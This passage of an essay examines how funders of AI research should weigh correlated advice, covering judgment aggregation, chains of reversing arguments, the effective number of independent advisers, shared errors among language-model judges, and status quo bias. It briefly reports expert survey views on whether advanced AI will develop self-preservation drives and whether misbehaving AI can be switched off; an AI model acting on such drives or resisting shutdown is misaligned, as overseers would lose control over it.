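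Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, asked which procedure is more likely to find the right answer. In their basic model, all voters have the same chance of judging a premise correctly and make errors independently of one another. They found that voting on the premises is always more likely to reach the right answer for the right reasons, and usually more likely to reach the right answer for any reason.

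*Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the work, describes the exceptions. Voting on the conclusion can be more reliable than voting on each premise when there are few voters, when the voters aren't very accurate and when each premise is unlikely to be true, because voters can be right by accident. For example, someone who wrongly doubts one premise will still correctly reject a grant that fails on the other.

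The table applies their model to grants. Each of the two premises is true half the time, independently of the other, so a quarter of the proposed grants are good.

| Advisers and their accuracy on each premise | What they vote on | Good grants refused | Bad grants funded | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 advisers, 60% | Premises | 58% | 19% | 71% |
| 3 advisers, 60% | Conclusion | 70% | 12% | 73% |
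| 3 advisers, 80% | Premises | 20% | 7% | 90% |
| 3 advisers, 80% | Conclusion | 30% | 5% | 89% |
| 101 advisers, 60% | Premises | 4% | 1% | 98% |
| 101 advisers, 60% | Conclusion | Over 99% | Almost none | 75% |

With three weak advisers, voting on the conclusion is right slightly more often, but this is because it refuses more grants of every kind. A funder who refused every grant would be right even more often, 75% of the time. With 101 such advisers, voting on the conclusion amounts to refusing every grant. Each adviser has a 36% chance of judging both premises correctly, so a majority almost never supports a good grant. This gives some support to Wiblin's conjecture, since a method can look accurate while missing nearly every grant worth funding.

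Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, thought part of the original comparison was unfair. To check whether a group was right about its reasons, Bovens and Rabinowicz had required a majority of voters to hold the same complete view, and counted any other result as a mistake. Hartmann and Sprenger instead used a rule that picks the most common complete view. Voting on the premises still did better at judging the whole situation correctly.

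They also discuss when the reasons for a decision matter. Suppose a city council rejects a harbour because it expects no profit. If the harbour would have been profitable but would have badly damaged a marine reserve, the council made the right decision for the wrong reason. This does the council no harm unless someone challenges the decision or the council's reputation suffers. A funder's wrong reasons can matter more. If a funder rejects alignment research because it seems useless, when the real problem is publishing it, the funder won't think of paying for the research and sharing the results privately.

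Voting on premises can also go wrong, because the judgments in these models are all or nothing and a premise with a 60% chance of being true gets a yes. If the advisers in the earlier example all thought publication was 60% likely to be safe, they would vote yes and approve a grant with an expected value of −0.2. *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions* considers a version that accounts for the size of each majority, which might help. But the funder mainly needs to keep the probabilities and combine them with the stakes before deciding.

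The result can also depend on how a committee divides the question. Suppose one adviser thinks publication will hasten deployment by making products better, another thinks it will do so by helping rivals catch up, and a third expects neither. If they vote on each route separately, they reject both by two to one, even though two of the three expect publication to hasten deployment. A committee that lists every way a grant could do harm may therefore vote down each item and miss that most of its members expect harm.

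A funder can't assign some perspectives to any one premise of an argument. Karnofsky pointed out that many useful rules of thumb are of the form "plans like this don't turn out well", for reasons that are hard to foresee. It seems best to use premises for the considerations that people can state, and to keep rules like these as a check on the result.

### When each argument reverses the last

Looking for the decisive argument and then following it is also risky for a funder, as Bostrom's example of nanotechnology shows. The example, which partly follows the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is about whether to support more funding for nanotechnology.

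| New consideration | What it implies |
|---|---|
| It could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it |
| It could also lead to new weapons of mass destruction. | Don't fund it |
| Someone will develop it anyway, and irresponsible people would be worse. | Fund it |
| Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare. | Don't add funding |
| Serious preparation starts only once a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer. | Start as soon as possible |
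| Superintelligent AI could remove the risks of nanotechnology, but not the reverse, so it should come first. | Oppose funding |
| Opposition would annoy scientists and cost influence over how they develop it. | Don't oppose it, and work with them on safeguards |

Bostrom saw no reason to think the sequence ends there. Each consideration is plausible, and someone who stopped at any point could have thought they had found the crucial one. Counting them as seven votes would be a mistake, because most of them are replies to earlier ones. For example, the argument about preparation time is compatible with the benefits to medicine, because it assumes that somebody will develop the technology and is only about when.

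A series of crucial considerations can also lead back to the original conclusion. The EA Forum's entry on crucial considerations describes someone who becomes vegan because of how farms treat animals. They then decide that eating meat is permissible because it causes more animals to exist, but later conclude that farm animals' lives are so bad that causing more of them to exist is a reason not to eat meat. This makes them vegan again for a different reason, and further arguments about wild animals and the climate follow.

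Bostrom gave several reasons why this happens so often to people who try to do the most good overall. Billions of people have tried to live healthy and successful lives, so the basics of that are well known, but nobody has comparable experience of improving the next billion years. We may also be near a turning point in history, close enough to see roughly what will matter but not what to do about it. Some of the tools for thinking about such questions are also new.

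A simple model shows how much to trust the latest argument. Suppose that after each reversal there is a chance *r* that another one remains to be found. The current sign is right if the number of remaining reversals is even, which has a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

The latest argument gives the right sign 67% of the time if *r* is 50%, and 53% of the time if *r* is 90%. The figure never falls below half, so the latest argument should always get some weight. But suppose the funder thought that a grant did 10 units of good until a new argument suggested 10 units of harm. The grant's expected value is −3.3 if *r* is 50%, and only −0.5 if *r* is 90%.

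This is close to Bostrom's own advice. He said that a radical new argument should still change our estimates, but by less than it seems to warrant, because people keep discovering such arguments. His advice gives Karnofsky's weight limit some unexpected support, since Bostrom is better known for following arguments to strange conclusions. But it applies just as much to arguments a person already believes, so a funder who discounts the newest reason against a grant should remember that the reason for it may also be just one in a series of arguments that each reverse the conclusion.

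The advice also doesn't justify ignoring new arguments until they are complete. Bostrom described some ideas as components of crucial considerations. These ideas don't change any decision yet, but may once someone finds a missing piece. Such an idea deserves almost no weight in this year's grant decisions, but perhaps a good deal of a researcher's time.

Bostrom also suggested that people who suspect they are on a ladder give more weight to near-term and convenient aims. For example, someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic might favor the selfish part until the altruistic reasoning becomes stable. This acknowledges the uncertainty, but a funder who took it very far would end up choosing whatever was comfortable and justifying it as humility.

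His other suggestions fit AI grants better. He advised against hasty action, especially if it is irreversible, and recommended more analysis to find the missing considerations. The funder whose five perspectives share one premise could pay for the research now, hold back the results and find out how earlier findings reached the companies that build the most powerful systems.

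## What agreement is worth when perspectives are correlated

Perspectives are correlated when their errors tend to go the same way because of shared sources, assumptions or incentives. Five perspectives that all rest on one premise are an extreme case. More often, a funder's advisers have read some of the same papers and worked for some of the same organizations, but each also knows things the others don't. Ten such advisers who agree usually give the funder more evidence than one, but less than ten who made up their minds separately, and the funder can estimate roughly how much less.

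### Counting the independent opinions in a group

Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a grant's value. Every estimate has an error with variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation), and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If the funder averages the estimates, the variance of the average's error is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

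An average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of perspectives, meaning how many independent ones would be as informative as the correlated ones the funder has.

| Correlation between errors | 2 advisers | 5 advisers | 10 advisers | 100 advisers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
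| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, a group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent advisers. Each adviser's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of the adviser's own. Averaging over more people shrinks the individual part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. At a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

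In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler found that these limits "tend to be remarkably low" and that the value of each additional source can fall quickly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a note in the same journal, called their result surprising.

Correlated errors make averaging much less effective at preventing sign errors. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, averaging five independent estimates cut the chance of approving a harmful action from 16% to 1%. If the five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 10%, and with a hundred such judges it is still 8%.

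One independent adviser can therefore add more than many correlated ones. If the errors of ten advisers have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, adding 90 more like them raises the effective number from 1.8 to 1.98. Adding one equally accurate adviser whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs raises it to 2.8, but only if the funder gives that adviser about 35% of the total weight. If the new adviser gets one vote in eleven, the effective number is only 2.2.

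The correlation in the formula is between the advisers' errors, not their opinions. Two good doctors usually agree on a diagnosis because both are right, so their agreement is no reason to discount them. A low effective number means that adding members of the same kind won't help much. The group can still be reliable if each member is nearly always right.

### A formula that allows for correlation

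In a comment on his GiveWell post, Karnofsky conceded that his formula's assumption of independence "exaggerates the added robustness one gets from each additional model". Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him that someone with two models, A and B, might notice a slight variation on A and add it as a third. This adds very little information but can change the combined answer a lot. For example, if A values a grant at −3 and B values it at +4, and both are equally certain, their average is +0.5. Adding a near-copy of A counts the same reasoning twice and changes the sign, lowering the average to −0.7.

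Another reader, Colin Rust, supplied a correction in October 2014, and Karnofsky added a link to it in his technical companion piece. Let *V* be the matrix of the perspectives' variances and covariances, and let *W* be its inverse. Then

combined estimate = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*e*ⱼ ÷ Σ *W*ᵢⱼ

where both sums run over every pair of *i* and *j*. If the errors are uncorrelated, this is the same as Karnofsky's formula. Rust pointed out that it gives the weighted average with the least variance whether or not the errors follow a normal distribution. It does require the variances to be finite, and it fails if one perspective exactly duplicates another.

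In the third section's example, the funder refused the AI grant because a track record (−2) and a group of experts (−1), each with an uncertainty of 2, outweighed an explicit model (+4) with an uncertainty of 3. But the experts may have based their opinion largely on the track record. Suppose the errors of these two outside views have a correlation of 0.75.

| Which errors are correlated | Weight of explicit model | Weight of track record | Weight of experts | Combined estimate |
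|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 41% | 41% | −0.5 |
| Track record and experts (0.75) | 28% | 36% | 36% | +0.04 |
| Explicit model and experts (0.75) | −6% | 50% | 57% | −1.8 |

The result becomes positive once the correlation between the two outside views exceeds about 0.69. A result of +0.04, with an uncertainty of about 1.6, is little reason to fund, but it changes what seemed a modest case for refusing into a toss-up that deserves more investigation.

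Correlation doesn't always help the unusual option. In the last row, the funder is assumed to have built the explicit model from the same experts' papers, so the model and the experts share errors instead. The grant then looks much worse than it did at first, and the explicit model gets a negative weight. A negative weight can make sense here because, if the less reliable of two related estimates is much higher than the other, their shared error is probably raising both, and the true value is probably lower than either.

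The correction therefore makes the answer depend on numbers that a funder can only guess. Its main practical use may be to check how much correlation would reverse a decision. Here the threshold is 0.69, which is quite plausible for experts who have studied the same history.

### Whether a follower's agreement counts

People often believe something because someone they trust believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether such followers add anything to the case for the belief.

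In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Because they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, their agreement adds no evidence, however many followers there are. On Goldman's account, another person's agreement adds evidence only if, given what the guru already believed, that person was more likely to agree if the claim was true than if it was false.

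Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that the number of people who agree can matter even when they depend on the same source. People who rely on an expert may have good reasons for choosing that expert, watch for signs of unreliability and be ready to object.

Suppose an AI researcher is right 70% of the time about whether a project would help or harm. A colleague always agrees when the researcher is right, and spots the mistake 40% of the time when the researcher is wrong. If the colleague agrees, the chance that the researcher is right rises to 80%. Agreement from an equally accurate and fully independent researcher would raise it to 84%, while agreement from a colleague who agrees whether or not the researcher is right would leave it at 70%.

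So Goldman and Lackey are both right about some followers, and a funder needs to work out which kind its advisers are. It helps to ask whether an adviser has ever disagreed with the people they usually rely on, and about what. Even careful followers can add little as a group. If ten colleagues would all spot the same 40% of mistakes, the last nine will catch nothing the first missed. A colleague who checks the researcher's reasoning may also be unable to tell that the data behind it were wrong.

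### Experiments on people

A funder who practises cluster thinking alone has to come up with all the perspectives. Karnofsky's post quotes Tetlock's view that foxes often do in their heads what other people would do with a group of hedgehogs. One commenter, Michael Miller, objected that such a person has only beliefs about what the perspectives would imply, rather than the perspectives themselves, and that these beliefs may be wrong.

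Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested a simple version of the idea in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Then they unexpectedly asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from somebody else, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

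This suggests that one person's opinions are highly correlated, but less so once the person has had time to forget the first answer. The experiment may be too pessimistic about cluster thinking, because guessing again is less demanding than deliberately switching from a causal model to a track record. Even so, a funder has reason to doubt that five perspectives written down in one afternoon are worth nearly as much as five advisers.

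Groups have a different problem because people copy each other. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, had 144 students answer questions about geography and crime in groups of twelve. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Only some learned what the others in their group had guessed. Their guesses moved closer together and they became more confident, but their groups' collective error didn't fall. An outsider who saw only the final answers would have taken the narrow range as a sign that the group knew a lot.

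Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, an experiment with 1,360 people. When everyone in a group could see the guesses of the same number of others, the group's average became more accurate, because people whose first guesses were poor tended to change them more. When everyone could see one central person's guess, the average moved towards it, becoming more accurate if that pulled it towards the truth and less accurate if not.

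Discussion among equals can therefore make a group more accurate while making its members more alike. Deferring to a few prominent people is riskier, because the group's accuracy then depends on whether those people are right. All these questions had answers that somebody could look up. People may be worse at knowing how far to trust their own judgment about whether AI research will do harm in ten years, because they have had little feedback on such judgments.

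### When the advisers are language models

It is easy to ask several AI models about a grant, but their opinions may not be independent. Researchers can measure how often language models make the same errors by using tests with right and wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with three wrong answers to choose from, two models that were both wrong picked the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so choosing advisers from different companies evidently isn't enough to make their errors independent. Two models, one from Google and one from the company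 Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though the companies had announced no connection between them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not have raised that number above about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

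Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong about 9% of those, whereas Kohli would have expected about 0.02% with independent judges. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting votes based on the correlations did better than a simple majority on one dataset and worse on another, so Rust's approach may not work well when a funder has to estimate the correlations from limited data.

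Kohli estimated that ten human judges would be equivalent to about 4 to 6 independent ones on the same kinds of task. The comparison is rough, partly because the human majority also defined the right answers.

Several other tests found a similar loss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84% of legal questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions, but a user counting votes couldn't tell which one.

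A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 AI judges that checked product information for online shops. They counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Their errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with new instructions.

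#### What an average correlation leaves out

The effective number depends on how often pairs of advisers err together, so a funder can't use it to work out how often all of them do. Suppose three advisers are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were unrelated. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never.

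*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in one test failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics questions, while calculations based on pairs of models predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on just 17 questions. But it suggests that unanimous errors can be more common than the average correlation implies, and a funder is probably most confident when the advice is unanimous.

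The cause of a shared error is sometimes easy to find afterwards. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions, out of 198, on which every model gave the same answer and the official answer was different. Two of these weren't genuine shared errors. In each of the other four, the models had all relied on the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a chemical quantity per mole. Nobody could have discovered this by comparing the models' answers.

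Correlated AI advice could also leave good projects without support. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for a job. If 20 employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1 applicant in 300 would have been rejected by all of them. When each employer instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some rejections should coincide, because some applicants are a bad match for the job. But if 20 funders screened proposals with similar models and one model misjudged an unusual project, the other funders might reject it too.

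None of these studies asked models to judge AI grants, where the right answer may stay unknown for decades. Newer models will make fewer errors on questions like those tested. But the finding that better models make more similar errors is a reason to expect the remaining errors to be harder to notice.

### How alike are the people who judge AI projects?

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between human advisers' errors about AI interventions. Doing so would require a list of past interventions whose signs are known. The available evidence is about how similar these advisers' backgrounds and opinions are. Similarity makes shared errors more likely but doesn't prove them.

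Critics within effective altruism have alleged that its members think very much alike. Carla Zoe Cremer argued in *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020) that the movement's preference for people who share its values made it homogeneous and too deferential to a few leaders. *Doing EA Better*, a 2023 post by about ten anonymous members, most of whom worked on existential risk, describes a small number of closely connected funders and reading lists dominated by a handful of authors. It also claims that people keep fundamental criticisms to themselves because they fear losing their funding.

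If that last claim is true, it matters a lot for cluster thinking. A funder who asks ten grantees for their views would hear ten supportive answers and have no way to tell that objections had been withheld. But the evidence for the claim is mostly personal observation and individual cases, which is perhaps unavoidable when people fear for their careers. Some other claims are easier to check. For example, the movement's main forum gives established users more voting power, and some have 16 times as much as others. This could make opinions more alike, but the post includes no measurement of the effect.

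The best example in the post is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to the effective altruism movement. Before FTX collapsed in 2022, a pseudonymous entry in a contest for criticism of the movement warned of the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like him, but it won no prize. This is consistent with a shared blind spot, but many professional investors with no connection to the movement also trusted FTX, so similar backgrounds can't be the whole explanation.

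The evidence about AI safety in particular is somewhat better. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024. Eight said the field was too insular, and four said its members don't think independently enough. One interviewee suspected that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring".

The experts in the same interviews disagreed substantially. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Five thought the existence of the three leading AI companies was probably bad, although another saw possible benefits in OpenAI's habit of releasing its models widely. The interviewer had expected more agreement on the standard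 views.

These numbers are hard to generalize from. The interviewer looked for people with diverse opinions, which would exaggerate disagreement. He or she also asked them to set aside what others thought, which would hide deference. Everyone invited took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, which would exaggerate agreement. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, though several interviewees criticized it. The interviewer also didn't raise every subject with everyone, so if four people are counted as holding a view, some of the other 13 may have held it too.

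Surveys that include other AI researchers find a wider range of opinion. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
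| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ most on whether people exaggerate the risks and whether an off switch would work, but they are much closer on self-preservation. About 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a funder could find support for that view without asking safety specialists.

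Field also found that people's answers were correlated. Those who regarded future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that we could simply switch off a misbehaving system. If an expert gives a funder all three opinions, they may therefore all come from one underlying view of AI.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. Learning about these ideas may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. How much to trust each group depends partly on which explanation is right, and the survey data can't show that.

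The survey was also small. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten respondents (9%) were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Their average answers may describe that fellowship better than they describe safety researchers as a whole, and they don't show how much the fellows disagreed with each other.

The evidence shows that expert agreement is more informative on some questions than on others. A group of safety researchers will probably agree that AI could be catastrophic, but a funder should attribute much of that agreement to who joins the field. The same people disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and what might prevent it. If they still agree that a particular grant would help, their agreement is more informative, unless they all learned about the grant from the same person.

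### Getting more independent perspectives

The easiest remedy is for advisers to write down their views before they talk to each other. Each could give a verdict, a probability that the project does harm, and their main reason. The funder can then see whether people who agree after the meeting also agreed before it. *Doing EA Better* recommends the more elaborate Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and explanations over several rounds. The experts can still learn from each other, but prominent people have less influence than in a meeting because nobody knows who made each argument. The experiment by Becker and colleagues gives some reason to think this helps.

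Recording views early doesn't remove errors that the advisers already picked up from the same sources. To remove those errors, the funder has to find out where the advisers' opinions came from. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision-maker should combine the opinions of experts who share some of their information, and found that the effects of this overlap can be surprising.

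Advisers who share evidence can all oppose a grant that their combined evidence favors. Suppose two advisers have read the same study, which suggests that a grant is worth −6. Each also has one piece of private evidence suggesting that it is worth +4. All three pieces of evidence are independent and equally reliable. Each adviser averages the study with their own evidence and reports −1. The funder sees two experts opposing the grant. But the three pieces of evidence average (−6 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3, or about +0.7, so the grant looks good.

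Both advisers reasoned correctly from what they knew, but the funder mistakenly counted the study twice. Rust's formula can't fix this, because any weighted average of −1 and −1 is −1. Someone has to ask each adviser for the evidence behind the verdict. For an AI grant, this could mean asking whether the advisers' fears about publication come from separate cases or from the same well-known story about one alignment method.

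The other remedy is to consult people who have different evidence. For a grant to publish alignment research, these people might include an engineer who has turned published findings into products, or a security specialist who knows how attackers use such findings. *Doing EA Better* argues that effective altruism has neglected whole disciplines with relevant experience, such as the study of disaster risk. Several experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* wanted more contact with academic researchers and social scientists.

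Such people will often know less about AI safety but can still be useful. Suppose a funder has ten advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and finds an outsider whose errors are typically 50% larger but unrelated to theirs. With suitable weights, adding the outsider raises the effective number of independent advisers from 1.8 to about 2.3, while adding ninety more insiders would raise it only to about 2.0.

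This works only if the funder picks outsiders for what they know and not for their verdict. Enough people have opinions about AI that a funder can find someone to oppose almost any grant, so the funder learns very little from finding an opponent. The funder learns more by choosing the engineer and the security specialist first, and then asking whether they object.

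## How conventional choices gain weight

A funder who has consulted people with different knowledge may still return to the familiar option. People may favor a convention because they have evidence that it works, because they prefer to keep the default, or because they expect to suffer personally for standing out. Only the first reason bears on whether a project helps or harms, but someone weighing perspectives can mistake the other two for sound judgment.

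### Evidence that the convention works

Some practices last because people who dropped them did worse. In his post for GiveWell, Karnofsky suggested trusting a conventional answer more the harder intelligent people have tried to beat it, though someone who knows the subject unusually well has less reason to defer.

Popularity is a poor substitute for a track record because people copy each other. The economists Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) describe a process called statistical herding, in which each investor has some private information and also sees what earlier investors chose. Once enough earlier choices agree, they outweigh any one investor's private information. Everyone afterwards sensibly copies them, so these later choices add no new evidence.

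Suppose that half of all grants of some new kind do good, and that each funder's private information is right about the sign 65% of the time. The funders decide one after another, following their own information until one side leads by two, after which everyone copies that side. The group then settles on the wrong answer about 22% of the time, even with a thousand funders. A majority vote among five funders who decided separately would be wrong about 24% of the time, so a thousand funders deciding in sequence are only slightly more accurate than five deciding independently.

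A programme can also survive for years without anyone learning whether it works. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, noted that far less than 1% of spending on public programmes went to evaluation. They cited a review of 29 large social programmes, which found that most evaluations were inconclusive. Policymakers tended to regard the programmes as successes anyway.

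### A preference for the default

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also ran experiments with 486 students. Some read a decision problem in which all the options were new, while others read the same problem with one option described as the current arrangement.

In one problem, a highway safety commission had to divide its research budget between safer cars and safer roads. One of the four options gave 70% to cars and 30% to roads:

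| Which split was the default | Students who chose 70/30 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| The 70/30 split | 52% |
| A different split | 16% |

Across all the problems of this type, the share of people who chose an option when it was the default was roughly 17 percentage points plus 83% of its share when there was no default. Unpopular options therefore gained the most. Becoming the default would raise an option's share from 10% to about 25%, but from 80% to only about 83%.

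The pattern also appeared in real decisions. In 1986, about 10% of new Harvard employees chose the standard Blue Cross health plan, compared with 31% of those who had joined earlier. Fewer than 4% of employees switched plans in a typical year.

Keeping a default can be reasonable, since switching or repeating the analysis may take a lot of time or money. A person who has forgotten why the current option was chosen may also assume there was a good reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that this assumption could explain the budget results, because the students had almost no other information.

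Another of their problems came closer to testing pure preference. A car dealer tells a customer that a red car has arrived, and three cars in other colours happen to arrive before the customer collects it. The order of arrival has no bearing on which colour is best, yet 53% of students chose red in this version, compared with 22% when no colour was the default. *Revisiting status quo bias* (Xiao, Lam and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original problems and found strong support for the bias in three, including the budget problem, but no substantial support in the one about car colours. So people clearly favour defaults, but it is less clear how much of this is bias, because the effect did not reappear where the default carried the least information.

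A classroom exercise that Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention in a note is better evidence of bias. Students first decided whether to launch a product, and over 90% did. They then learned that the first year had gone badly, and about 60% chose to keep investing. Other students read the same bad news but were told a different management team had launched the product. Only about 35% of them kept investing. A foundation could apply this by having someone other than the person who approved an AI grant decide whether to renew it.

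### The cost of standing out

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that managers sometimes ignore what they know and imitate other managers to protect their reputations. This can be rational for them even though it is bad for everyone else.

In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Some managers are good judges and the rest have worthless information, but no manager knows which kind they are. Employers see each manager's decision and later learn whether investing would have been profitable, then revise their opinion of the manager's ability.

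Suppose half the managers are good judges whose information is right 80% of the time, while the others' information is right 50% of the time. On average, a manager's information is right 65% of the time. An investment has a 60% chance of success. It gains 10 units if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails.

The first manager gets encouraging information, which raises the chance of success to 74% and makes the investment worth about +2, so he or she invests. The second manager sees this but has discouraging information, which cancels out the first manager's. The chance of success is back to 60%, and the investment is worth −2.

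The second manager should refuse. But employers reward managers for being right, and the investment is still more likely to succeed than fail. If employers take the decision at face value, they will think a manager who turns out to be right has a 62% chance of being a good judge, and one who turns out to be wrong has a 29% chance. On average, they will put the second manager's chance at 48% after investing and 42% after refusing. The second manager therefore invests, despite knowing that the investment is bad on balance.

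Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this kind of herding generally doesn't depend on good judges tending to make the same errors, though Scharfstein and Stein had believed it did. The example above works without that assumption. If good judges tend to err together, the pressure to conform is stronger, because disagreeing with a colleague is a sign that one of you is a bad judge.

None of this measures how grantmakers behave. Researchers have found that financial analysts' errors are correlated, as the model predicts, but this may also be because the analysts read the same reports. Still, a grant officer whose superiors judge them by how often their grants succeed has a similar incentive. An unusual AI project with a 20% chance of success can be an excellent grant, but it will probably fail and make the officer who chose it look wrong.

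### When a preference becomes a perspective

In a meeting, people rarely admit that they are attached to the default or afraid of embarrassment, and usually give a reason that sounds more like evidence.

| Why someone favours the convention | What they might say | What it shows about the sign |
|---|---|---|
| People have tried it and checked the results | "Projects like this have worked before." | Something, if they checked the right results |
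| It is the default | "We'd need a stronger case to change course." | Nothing |
| Choosing anything else would be embarrassing | "Serious funders don't do this." | Nothing, unless those funders investigated it |

Suppose a funder's causal model gives an unusual AI grant a value of +3, and the record of similar projects suggests −1. If the two estimates are equally uncertain, the average is +1. The funder then counts a colleague's reluctance to change course as a third perspective, at −2, and another colleague's embarrassment as a fourth, also at −2. If the funder treats all four as equally reliable, the average falls to −0.5, and the funder rejects the grant without having learned anything new about it.

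Some of these feelings do point to real losses. Bostrom's 2014 talk includes a comic chain of arguments about whether to vote in an election. One is that your friends will think you strange and disloyal if you don't vote, which might lose you influence you could have used for good. A loss like this belongs in the calculation at its actual size. If funding the unusual grant would annoy other foundations enough to prevent 0.2 units of good, the grant's value falls from +1 to +0.8, but the annoyance isn't another estimate of what the grant would achieve.

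If the unusual project were excellent, similar projects would be more likely to have a good track record, but colleagues who had never looked into it would be just as uncomfortable with it.

### Options that never reach the list

Convention can also do its work before any weighing starts, by deciding which options people consider.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought their experiments might understate status quo bias because their students could always see the alternatives on the page, whereas people in real life may not notice that they have a choice. Even people who notice may study only a few options close to the one they have. When Harvard added several health plans, including a cheaper version of Blue Cross, 466 of the 770 employees who switched that year moved from the standard Blue Cross plan to the cheaper one.

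An AI funder could easily do the same. A foundation that pays for a test of AI systems every year might compare it carefully with two other tests but never consider paying people to investigate accidents instead.

Adding more options won't remove the default's advantage. By Samuelson and Zeckhauser's estimates, 59% of people would choose the default over a single equally attractive alternative. With three such alternatives, 38.5% would choose the default and 20.5% would choose each alternative, so the default would go from being about 1.4 times as popular as each alternative to about 1.9 times.

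Hiding which option is the default may help more. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested this for a large American retirement fund, whose members could change how they divided their contributions between stocks and bonds every year at no cost. Only a third of the members surveyed thought their original choice was well informed, and a quarter called it a guess, yet only 28% had ever changed it. A foundation could ask an adviser to rank its AI projects without knowing which ones it already funds.

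### How much to defer

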